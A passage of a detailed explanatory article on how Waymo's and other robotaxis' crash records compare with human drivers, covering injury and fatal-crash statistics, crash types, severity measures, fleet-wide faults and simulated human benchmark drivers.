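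Combining the less favourable half of each study gives a pessimistic estimate for Waymo. In the four cities that both studies cover, Waymo counts about 175 injury crashes by its cars up to June 2026. At the human rates in the IIHS study, people driving the same distance in each city would have had about 379, so Waymo still had 54% fewer. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries, while the human rates miss many of them.

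Both studies are biased in Waymo's favour because some of its cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Of the crashes involving those empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had occupants. But empty cars can't explain the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside and airbag crashes fell by a similar amount.

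### San Francisco and Austin

The IIHS results vary widely between cities. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin.

The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which the human rate predicts 1.9. With one crash instead of two, Waymo would have had about half the human rate. A Poisson calculation gives a range from 87% fewer crashes than the human rate predicts to nearly four times as many. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the company reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

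The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes in 16 million miles. Luck could explain part of why it is disappointing, since the 95% range runs from about 4% to 58% fewer crashes than human drivers. The benchmark may explain more, because Waymo's cars stayed mostly within the city while the human figures covered a much larger area that includes Oakland. Teoh and colleagues considered this a reasonable comparison, but city streets are usually more dangerous than suburban ones.

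Minor crashes also seem more likely to go unrecorded in the San Francisco area than in Phoenix. Someone was injured in 53% of the human crash involvements in San Francisco's police records, compared with 29% in Phoenix's. Arizona's lower threshold for reporting damage, $300 against California's $1,000, may explain some of this difference. If the Californian records are missing many minor crashes, human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers, though that figure is based on only five crashes.

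### The RAVE checklist

A researcher has so many choices to make that they could pick the ones that give the answer they want. The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which Scanlon and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to prevent this. It lists the main problems in such studies and ways to deal with them. Waymo says it is becoming an international standard.

The checklist recommends making the human and machine crash data as comparable as possible. One of its main recommendations is to reconcile the different rules for reporting crashes, which Waymo and IIHS both tried to do in different ways.

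Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles between crashes. Suppose one automated car goes 1 million miles between crashes, compared with 750,000 for human drivers in the same conditions, and another goes 500,000, compared with 250,000. The first car has 25% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and the second has 50% fewer. The two may seem equally impressive when measured in miles between crashes, because both go 250,000 miles farther than human drivers.

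Researchers from both Waymo and IIHS helped write the checklist. Waymo did not fund the IIHS study, but the researchers who conducted it had already worked with Waymo's staff on how to do such studies. The study also uses the mileage that Waymo reports. Neither fact is a reason to reject its result, especially since Teoh and colleagues judged the crashes for themselves. Still, outside access to the mileage records would make both studies more convincing.

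### Which human drivers?

Both studies compare Waymo with human drivers in general, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This is the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes Waymo would prevent by replacing typical human driving. It is less useful to a careful driver who wants to know whether she would be safer in a driverless taxi.

Machines' crash rates are hard to compare with those of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles those people drive. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records all the sober trips that end safely. Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulated traffic conflicts, but that doesn't produce a crash rate per mile.

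For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles and have 40% of the injury crashes. The remaining drivers have 60% of the crashes in 90% of the miles, so their rate is two-thirds of the average, or about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 73% lower. For the remaining drivers to match Waymo, the impaired and distracted drivers would need to have about 84% of all injury crashes while still covering only 10% of the miles. That seems unlikely, although the best drivers may well come closer to Waymo's rate than the average driver does.

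Newer cars are also a tougher benchmark because they have better safety equipment, but the difference is small. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Jang cites, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

Someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber with a human driver needs another benchmark, the crash rate of ride-hailing drivers. These drivers may crash less than average because they drive for a living, or more because they work long hours and keep checking an app. Waymo points out that no public data on their crashes and mileage cover a wide range of outcomes, so this comparison cannot yet be made well.

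### Why deaths are harder to compare

People fear fatal crashes most, but they are so rare that even a large fleet has few. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive for their death rate to be compared with that of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the Poisson formula, the chance of no deaths is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of deaths. This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3, which at the American death rate takes 275 million miles. If a self-driving fleet drove that far without a death, we could therefore say with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

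Each death raises the number of miles required. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much more driving, because researchers would need data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's cars have driven nearly 275 million miles. The L.A. Times lists three fatal crashes involving them, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a Tesla going about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, according to the *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

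Only the first two belong in a calculation based on Waymo's published miles, because the Dallas crash happened after June 2026 and in a city the mileage figures leave out.

The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts the people who died instead of the vehicles involved. The IIHS study provides a closer one. Human drivers in its four urban areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate a lower rate with 95% confidence.

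| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, using the national death rate | Miles needed, using the IIHS rate for city streets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo's cars were in 2. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of 2 or fewer would be e^(−5.98) × (1 + 5.98 + 5.98² ÷ 2), or about 6%. This is encouraging evidence, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more.

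The result is also fragile, because one more death would raise the chance to about 15% and the newspaper's list may be incomplete. A crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). If that person dies, the count will rise to four, but a fair calculation would then also have to include all the miles Waymo's cars have driven since June.

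Leaving out the deaths that Waymo didn't cause would bring its count to zero, but it wouldn't make the evidence much stronger. The human benchmark would then also have to leave out drivers who weren't at fault, such as those in the other vehicles the Tesla hit. If half of the human drivers in fatal crashes were at fault, the expected number would fall from 6 to 3, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%.

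### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The L.A. Times counted 18 crashes in California involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in roughly the first nine months of 2026. That would be 1.8 crashes per million miles if Zoox's cars drove 10 million miles, or 18 per million if they drove 1 million.

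An outsider can only work out how far a fleet would need to have driven to match human drivers' crash rate. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered possibly worth reporting to the police. Human drivers have 4.06 such crashes per million miles, so they would have 41 in about 10 million miles. By this measure, Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers only if they drove further than that.

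Waymo's crash record doesn't show how often other companies' cars crash, because those cars use different software and sometimes different sensors. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the L.A. Times that the best technology has fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want crash reports to describe damage and injuries in standard terms, because having three researchers read every description will become impractical as fleets grow.

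## Comparing the kinds and consequences of crashes

A driverless fleet can crash less often overall than human drivers but have one kind of crash more often. The invented figures below compare human drivers and a driverless fleet over 10 million miles each.

| Type of crash | Human crashes | Fleet crashes | Change in rate | Share of human crashes | Share of fleet crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
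| Intersection | 60 | 4 | −93% | 60% | 13% |
| Rear-end | 30 | 14 | −53% | 30% | 47% |
| Pedestrian | 10 | 12 | +20% | 10% | 40% |
| All | 100 | 30 | −70% | 100% | 100% |

The fleet has 70% fewer crashes but hits more pedestrians, a difference that can be seen only by comparing the rates for each type of crash. Crash composition, the share of each type among all crashes, is harder to interpret. The shares of rear-end and pedestrian crashes both rise, even though the fleet has become better at avoiding rear-end crashes and worse at avoiding pedestrian crashes. Rear-end crashes make up a larger share only because intersection crashes fell even faster.

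### Waymo's crashes by type

Waymo publishes the number of its injury crashes by type, regardless of fault. The table compares these numbers with how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
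| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Crashes of every type in the table fell, so Waymo's total doesn't hide a problem like the one in the invented fleet. Intersection crashes account for almost half of the overall reduction. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* found the same 96% reduction at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

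The evidence is weaker for some other types of crash. Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, based on only three crashes. Their uncertainty interval runs from 62% fewer crashes to almost four times as many, so Waymo's larger and more recent count is the better guide.

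Front-to-rear crashes fell least. Waymo's cars had 88, compared with an expected 169. Each two-vehicle crash of this kind involves one car that hits and one that is hit, so Waymo's cars would be expected to be hit in about 85 of the 169. Their actual total is close to what it would be if they had never run into the vehicle ahead but other drivers had run into them as often as into anyone else.

Other data support this explanation. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones. The second figure is uncertain enough that there may have been no reduction. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (2026), Chris Wiacek of NHTSA reviewed federal crash reports on all companies' automated vehicles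 from July 2021 to June 2025. The other vehicle ran into the automated one in 256 of the 262 rear-end crashes involving a car without a safety driver.

In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) found that the most common type of crash involving early test cars was already a conventional vehicle running into the back of an automated one. The relative speed was below 10 mph in 60% of all the crashes they examined.

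The smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars cause many of them. The cars may still contribute to some, for example by braking for no good reason and getting hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues examined 53 rear-end crashes of automated cars, some with supervisors, that a person might have reported to the police. The automated car ran into the other vehicle in 3 of them. The researchers thought it was, or may have been, the main contributor in 7, including at least 4 in which it was the car that got hit.

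Some crashes don't fit neatly into one type. Understanding AI describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out while it was still moving. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The teenager started the sequence, but a human driver would probably have moved off his foot sooner.

### The mix of crashes across all companies

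*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) and human-driven vehicles. It doesn't compare crash rates because most companies don't publish their mileage.

The data on automated vehicles came from 3,773 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA. Removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the software wasn't driving left 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026. Only 828 of these fell within the years covered by NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, which ends in 2024. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' descriptions, using the same crash types as the national sample.

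Jang used two filters to remove trivial bumps from the companies' reports. One filter kept crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. The other kept crashes that would have led a reasonable person to call the police, according to written rules. Jang accepted a difference between humans and machines only if it appeared with both filters.

Tows were a misleading sign of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Companies often tow a car that can't continue by itself, even if only a sensor is damaged. When Jang counted every tow, the share of crashes that involved reversing seemed ten times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers, but no reversing crashes remained in the filtered sample once Jang ignored tows of the automated vehicle.

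The number of driverless crashes depends on whether cars with a remote operator count as driverless. Waymo reports that its driverless cars have no operator, whereas Cruise reported a remote one. Counting only cars with no operator gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and adding cars with a remote operator brings the total to 576. Jang therefore reported results for both definitions.

Two differences appeared under every definition. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, had 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among driverless cars that they had among human-driven ones. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. (These ranges use the broader definition of driverless.)

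The finding on single-vehicle crashes is more secure than the one on turning crashes. The language model tended to put too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so correcting its errors makes the driverless share smaller. Its coding of turns is harder to check, because the federal reports don't record which way both vehicles were heading. Its errors could account for the difference in turning crashes only if it had missed more than half of those involving driverless cars. A rougher check that used only the movements companies recorded supported the finding in most comparisons, but not after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated cars drive.

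A smaller share of crashes doesn't establish that driverless cars have fewer crashes of these types per mile, but Waymo's per-mile rates are available and show the same pattern. Single-vehicle crashes make up about 1% of Waymo's injury crashes and 7% of those in the human benchmark.

### Estimating exposure without mileage

Jang also used quasi-induced exposure to estimate how often automated cars run into the vehicle ahead. This method counts the vehicles that get hit instead of miles driven. A distracted driver hits whatever is in front, so a fleet that makes up 1% of traffic should make up about 1% of the vehicles hit from behind. If its cars drive like everyone else's, it should also make up about 1% of the vehicles that hit the one ahead.

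For human drivers in two-vehicle crashes, the ratio of hitting to getting hit is 1, since every such crash has one vehicle in each role. Jang found that driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio was similar excluding Waymo's cars (0.143), but so few crashes remained that the confidence interval was 0 to 0.45.

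The method assumes that vehicles get hit in proportion to how much they drive. If a fleet braked so abruptly that other drivers hit it twice as often as normal, only 50 of every 100 hits would reflect its share of traffic. Its true ratio would then be 12 ÷ 50, or 0.24, which is still far below 1. To explain the whole difference, its driving style would have to make other vehicles hit it about eight times as often as normal.

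Mileage data offer a check on this assumption. In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice and were hit 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, they hit other vehicles at 0.09 times the human rate. The ratio made Waymo's cars look slightly worse than they were, though two crashes are too few for a firm conclusion.

Jang also looked for signs of unusual stopping. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary at impact less often than human-driven cars in the same position (52% against 65%), so unusual stops don't seem to explain the ratio. But when two vehicles going the same way scraped sides, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases and the human-driven one in 6%, so stopping in a traffic lane may be a weakness in those crashes. Wiacek found that about a quarter of driverless cars hit in this way were picking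 up passengers, so some of the stops had an ordinary purpose.

Companies' descriptions of crashes can also introduce bias. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way based on the company's account. Jang therefore used the points of contact to calculate the ratio.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

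Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, reported results less favourable to automated vehicles. They matched each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles on the same type of road, in or near the same place and at a similar time. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79), and the odds that the vehicle was turning were 1.99 times as high (1.42 to 2.78).

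The researchers compared crashes with other crashes, not with trips that ended safely, so these figures are not crash rates. The paper's own summary, however, describes them as showing that such crashes happen more frequently. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes, 50 of them at dusk, and automated cars covering the same distance have 100 crashes, 20 of them at dusk. The odds of dusk are 20 to 80 for the automated cars and 50 to 950 for human drivers, so the odds ratio is 4.75, even though the automated cars had 60% fewer crashes at dusk.

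The result for dawn and dusk is also fragile. In the researchers' full data, which include partial automation, 3.5% of automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. The higher odds for automated vehicles appeared only after matching. Because the researchers matched crashes by time of day, the light should usually have been similar within each group, so the result probably depends on a few groups in which the light differed. Changing light could still interfere with cameras, as Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest, but their study is weak evidence that it makes automated cars crash more than people do.

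Abdel-Aty and Ding's result on turning and Jang's could both be correct, although they seem to contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted any crash in which the vehicle had been turning, whereas Jang separated turns across another vehicle's path from other turns. A cautious car might rarely pull out in front of oncoming traffic but often get hit from behind while it hesitates in a right turn.

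The studies also covered different vehicles and crashes. Jang's comparison included only driverless operation, while Abdel-Aty and Ding's records included supervised test cars and some cars that a person was driving at the time. They also compared company reports, which include trivial bumps, with police records, which mostly omit them. Neither study measured how often automated cars crash per turn, which would require knowing how many turns the cars made.

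### Measuring the harm

Severe crashes matter more than minor ones, but minor ones are easier to study because they happen more often. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) sorted collisions into four classes, from S0 (mildest) to S3 (most severe). Its 6.1 million supervised miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in S0 and S1 collisions, but not in S2 or S3. Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for comparisons of more serious harm.

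| Outcome | Miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 271.3 million | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Insurance claim for property damage | 25.3 million | about 75 | 9 | −88% |
| Insurance claim for injury | 25.3 million | about 25 | 2 | −92% |

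Injury grade is the most direct measure of harm. American police grade each person in a crash as killed, seriously injured, slightly injured, possibly injured or unhurt. These grades depend on an officer's impression at the scene, and the companies' federal reports use a different scale. Waymo therefore requests the police reports for its worst crashes and does not count a crash as serious until it has the report, so the count of three could rise. Even nine serious crashes would be 84% fewer than expected.

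Airbag deployment depends less on anyone's judgement, since a sensor triggers it. But it is a poor measure of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, who can be severely injured without setting off an airbag. In crashes where any airbag deployed, human drivers' own airbags went off about two-thirds of the time, while the Waymo's went off about one time in six. We would expect this difference if the other vehicle usually ran into the Waymo, because front airbags respond mainly to frontal impacts.

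The change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, called delta-v, is one of the best predictors of injury to the people inside. If a car going 20 mph hits a stationary car of the same weight and they move off together, both end up at 10 mph, so each has a delta-v of 10 mph. If a truck four times as heavy hits the stationary car at 20 mph instead, both end up at 16 mph. The car's delta-v is 16 mph and the truck's is 4 mph, which is why the people in the car are in more danger.

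Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes had a delta-v below 1 mph for both vehicles. This confirms that many were trivial, but it doesn't show that they were milder than human drivers' crashes, because no reliable figure exists for human drivers. Delta-v also doesn't measure harm that continues after the impact, and it would reveal almost nothing about the teenager's foot in Scottsdale or the woman dragged by the Cruise taxi.

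Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility. A third-party claim is a demand for payment by someone who says the insured vehicle harmed them, so a driver who runs into the back of a parked taxi will seldom have one against the taxi's owner. Di Lillo and colleagues, in research led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, compared third-party claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same areas. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injury. Jang, in the earlier paper on insurance pricing, reports the larger figures in the table. Compared with recent car models only, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims.

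Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Claims also depend on how people behave after a crash. People may be more willing to claim against a rich company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse, though any private settlements would make it look better. The claims are still useful evidence because they come from outside the crash reports and also indicate a large reduction.

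### Empty cars

Driverless taxis often travel empty, which lowers their injury counts, and Jang measured this effect. Among crashes severe enough to pass the filter, someone was injured in 65.6% of those with human-driven vehicles and 28.1% of those with driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only driverless cars with somebody inside raises the second figure to 43.8% and narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

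The adjustment is imperfect because occupied taxis may drive on different roads, at different times and at different speeds from empty ones. The sample is also small, with 80 occupied and 87 empty cars. The 42% applies to how often a crash injures someone, not how often crashes happen, so subtracting it from Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be a mistake.

Whether to remove the effect depends on the purpose of the comparison. A passenger wants to know her own risk, and counting empty cars makes it look lower than it is. City officials want to know how many people get hurt, so for them it is a real benefit that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel this benefit by adding traffic. At Waymo's current rates, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes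 increased.

### When many cars share one fault

Two fleets can cause the same average harm but pose very different risks. Suppose each fleet has 1,000 cars and averages 10 serious crashes a year. In the first fleet, each car independently has a 1% chance of crashing each year. In the second, there is a 1% chance each year that a shared fault makes all 1,000 cars crash, and otherwise none do.

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year is from the average. For *N* independent cars, each with probability *p* of crashing, it is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), which here is 3.1 crashes. If all the cars crash together or not at all, it is *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 99.5 crashes. The shared fault makes the standard deviation about 32 times (√1,000) as large without changing the average.

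Real fleets would lie in between. A third hypothetical fleet might average 9 independent crashes a year, with a 1% annual chance of a bad software update that causes 100 more.

| Fleet | Average per year | Standard deviation | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | 3.1 | Usually 4 to 16 crashes |
| Shared fault only | 10 | 99.5 | No crashes in 99 years out of 100, and 1,000 in the other |
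| Mixed | 10 | 10.4 | About 9 crashes in most years, and about 109 in one year out of 100 |

The shared fault causes only a tenth of the mixed fleet's crashes on average, but it more than triples the spread. It is also hard to detect in advance. There is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that ten years pass without the bad update, and during those years the mixed fleet would seem slightly safer than the independent one. Similarly, the confidence intervals for Waymo's record don't allow for a serious shared fault that hasn't appeared yet, because they assume that crashes are independent.

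This matters to insurers and hospitals, which have to prepare for bad years. An insurer covering the independent fleet would have to pay for more than 20 crashes less than once every 500 years on average, while an insurer covering the second fleet would need enough money for 1,000 crashes at once. Past claims are also less useful for predicting the risk of driverless cars because, as Jang notes, each software release can change that risk suddenly. Hospitals can treat 10 crash victims spread over a year much more easily than 1,000 in a day.

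The example leaves out the fleet owner's ability to stop every car, which is an advantage of a fleet. If the second fleet's owner noticed the fault and halted the cars after 50 crashes, the average would fall from 10 crashes a year to 0.5. Stopping the cars works for a fault that shows up gradually, such as the one that led groups of Waymo's cars into closed freeway lanes, but not for one that affects every car at the same moment.

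## Putting humans and machines in the same situation

Crash rates can be used to compare groups of drivers over many miles, but they can't show what a human would have done in a particular crash when a machine was driving. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by simulating a human driver in the same crash, assigning people at random to human or machine control, and estimating how often people fail at a task under given conditions.

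### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the fifth car in a queue at a stop sign, crossed quickly in front of that car and came out from behind a large SUV. The taxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. She had minor injuries.

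Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the company's car had braked to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure came from a computer model rather than from observing a real driver.

### Waymo's model driver

Waymo's long-standing model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no such driver exists, since everyone looks away sometimes.

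The model driver starts with an ordinary expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning left. When the car begins to turn, evidence builds up against that expectation, and the faster it builds up, the sooner the model driver responds. Waymo's staff mark by hand when the surprise begins and ends, and a formula fitted to real human crashes and near-crashes converts this into a response time. The model driver then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², either going straight or swerving left or right.

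Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo simulates all three manoeuvres and keeps whichever turns out best. A person would have to pick one without knowing the result, so this makes the model driver harder to beat.

Response time matters so much because a car travels far before its brakes take effect. At 50 km/h, it travels 13.9 metres in each second before it brakes. Braking steadily at 7.6 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, then takes another 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7.6), or 12.7 metres.

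| Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 6.9 m | 12.7 m | 19.6 m |
| 1.0 second | 13.9 m | 12.7 m | 26.6 m |

The extra half-second adds 7 metres to the stopping distance. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres away, the quicker driver just stops in time, while the slower one reaches the pedestrian at about 37 km/h.

### Replaying fatal crashes

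In a study that Waymo released in 2022, Scanlon and colleagues used the model driver to examine real fatal crashes. They requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. The researchers then excluded crashes that involved heavy vehicles, faster roads or places where the street layout had changed, which left 72. They reran each of these on a computer with Waymo's software in place of one of the people, a method called counterfactual simulation.

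In 52 simulations, the software took the place of the person who had created the danger, such as a driver who ran a red light. It avoided all 52 crashes, mostly by not doing what that person had done. In the other 39 simulations, it took the place of the person who had to respond. It avoided 20 of these crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, and in 3 another vehicle hit its vehicle from behind. That left 16 emergencies for comparing the software with the model driver.

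| | Waymo's software | Model driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence. It is more persuasive that the software did better than the model driver in all six cases where at least one of them crashed, mainly by responding earlier. Each of the six involved someone turning left across the car's path. In three, the model driver had not begun to brake or swerve by the time of impact.

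SAE also published this study, with the same figures, as Scanlon (2026), so the later date doesn't indicate a test of newer software.

All such results depend on the accuracy of the reconstructions. *Ozone* (2026), which describes a crash dataset for researchers, cautions that reconstructed movements are consistent with the crash report but are not measurements of what happened. Getting the start of a car's turn wrong by half a second would affect the result as much as a half-second difference in response time.

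### What the model driver inherits

The model driver follows the Waymo's path at the same speed until the danger appears, and only then takes over. Scanlon and colleagues designed it this way to test emergency responses separately from the caution that keeps a driver out of emergencies. In one of the Chandler crashes, the model driver did slightly worse than the human driver in the real crash, because the Waymo, whose speed it copied, was driving at the speed limit and the human had been driving just below it.

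If Waymo used its model the same way for Santa Monica, the 14 mph figure describes an attentive person suddenly put at the wheel of a car already going 17 mph past a line of school traffic. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, objected to the comparison in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), arguing that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off beforehand or taken another route.

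A rough calculation supports him. Over a given distance, equally hard braking takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to about 6 mph, and 17² − 6² is 253, so a car braking equally hard from any speed below √253, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped within that distance. The NTSB says the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. If the taxi had still been going 15 mph when the girl appeared the same distance ahead, it probably wouldn't have hit her.

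This doesn't show that most people would have driven at 15 mph. The limit where she crossed was 25 mph, and many parents late for work would have driven faster than the taxi. So Waymo may be right that its car did better than most human drivers would have, while Koopman is right that it did worse than a careful one. The federal investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a school zone concerns the comparison with a careful driver, which the 14 mph figure doesn't address.

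Waymo has a newer model, the Reference Driver, which is supposed to cover caution as well. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. The paper's simulated driver judges distance as people do, from how large another vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow, so it can miss a small change far away. It simulates many paths the other vehicle might take, and assumes that the vehicle will obey the rules of the road until it visibly doesn't. As surprises accumulate, it drops its plan and looks for a better one. The model also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving a foot between the pedals.

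The researchers adjusted the model by hand until it matched human behaviour when a car ahead braked suddenly and when an oncoming car crossed the centre line. They then tested it, unchanged, on a third situation, in which a car pulls out from the right without giving way. Testing on a new situation is good practice because a model with enough adjustable settings can match almost anything it was fitted to.

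According to Waymo (2026), the Reference Driver can show how a competent driver anticipates risks before a conflict begins. But all three situations in the research begin with another vehicle's sudden move, so they are a poor test of how the model would approach a school. Four of the seven researchers also work for Waymo. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least try the model on cases like Santa Monica.

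### The careful driver in UN rules

Regulators use model drivers too. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over all the driving for part of a trip. Such a system must avoid any collision that a "competent and careful" human could have prevented. The text published by UNECE, the UN body responsible for vehicle rules, provides two model drivers and three situations for deciding which collisions those are: another vehicle cuts in, moves out of the lane and reveals something ahead, or brakes hard.

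One of the model drivers works from fixed thresholds. When a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, the model allows 0.4 seconds for judging the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts. A car going 60 km/h travels 19 metres in that time. The model driver brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away, and it takes 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, the 7.6 m/s² in the table of stopping distances.

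The other model driver predicts where both vehicles are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested whether either of two human benchmark models drives like a competent and careful person. They took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded the everyday driving of thousands of American volunteers. In each, another car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each near-crash, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model respond instead.

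| | Fixed-threshold model | Predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the human | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Typical (median) difference from the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

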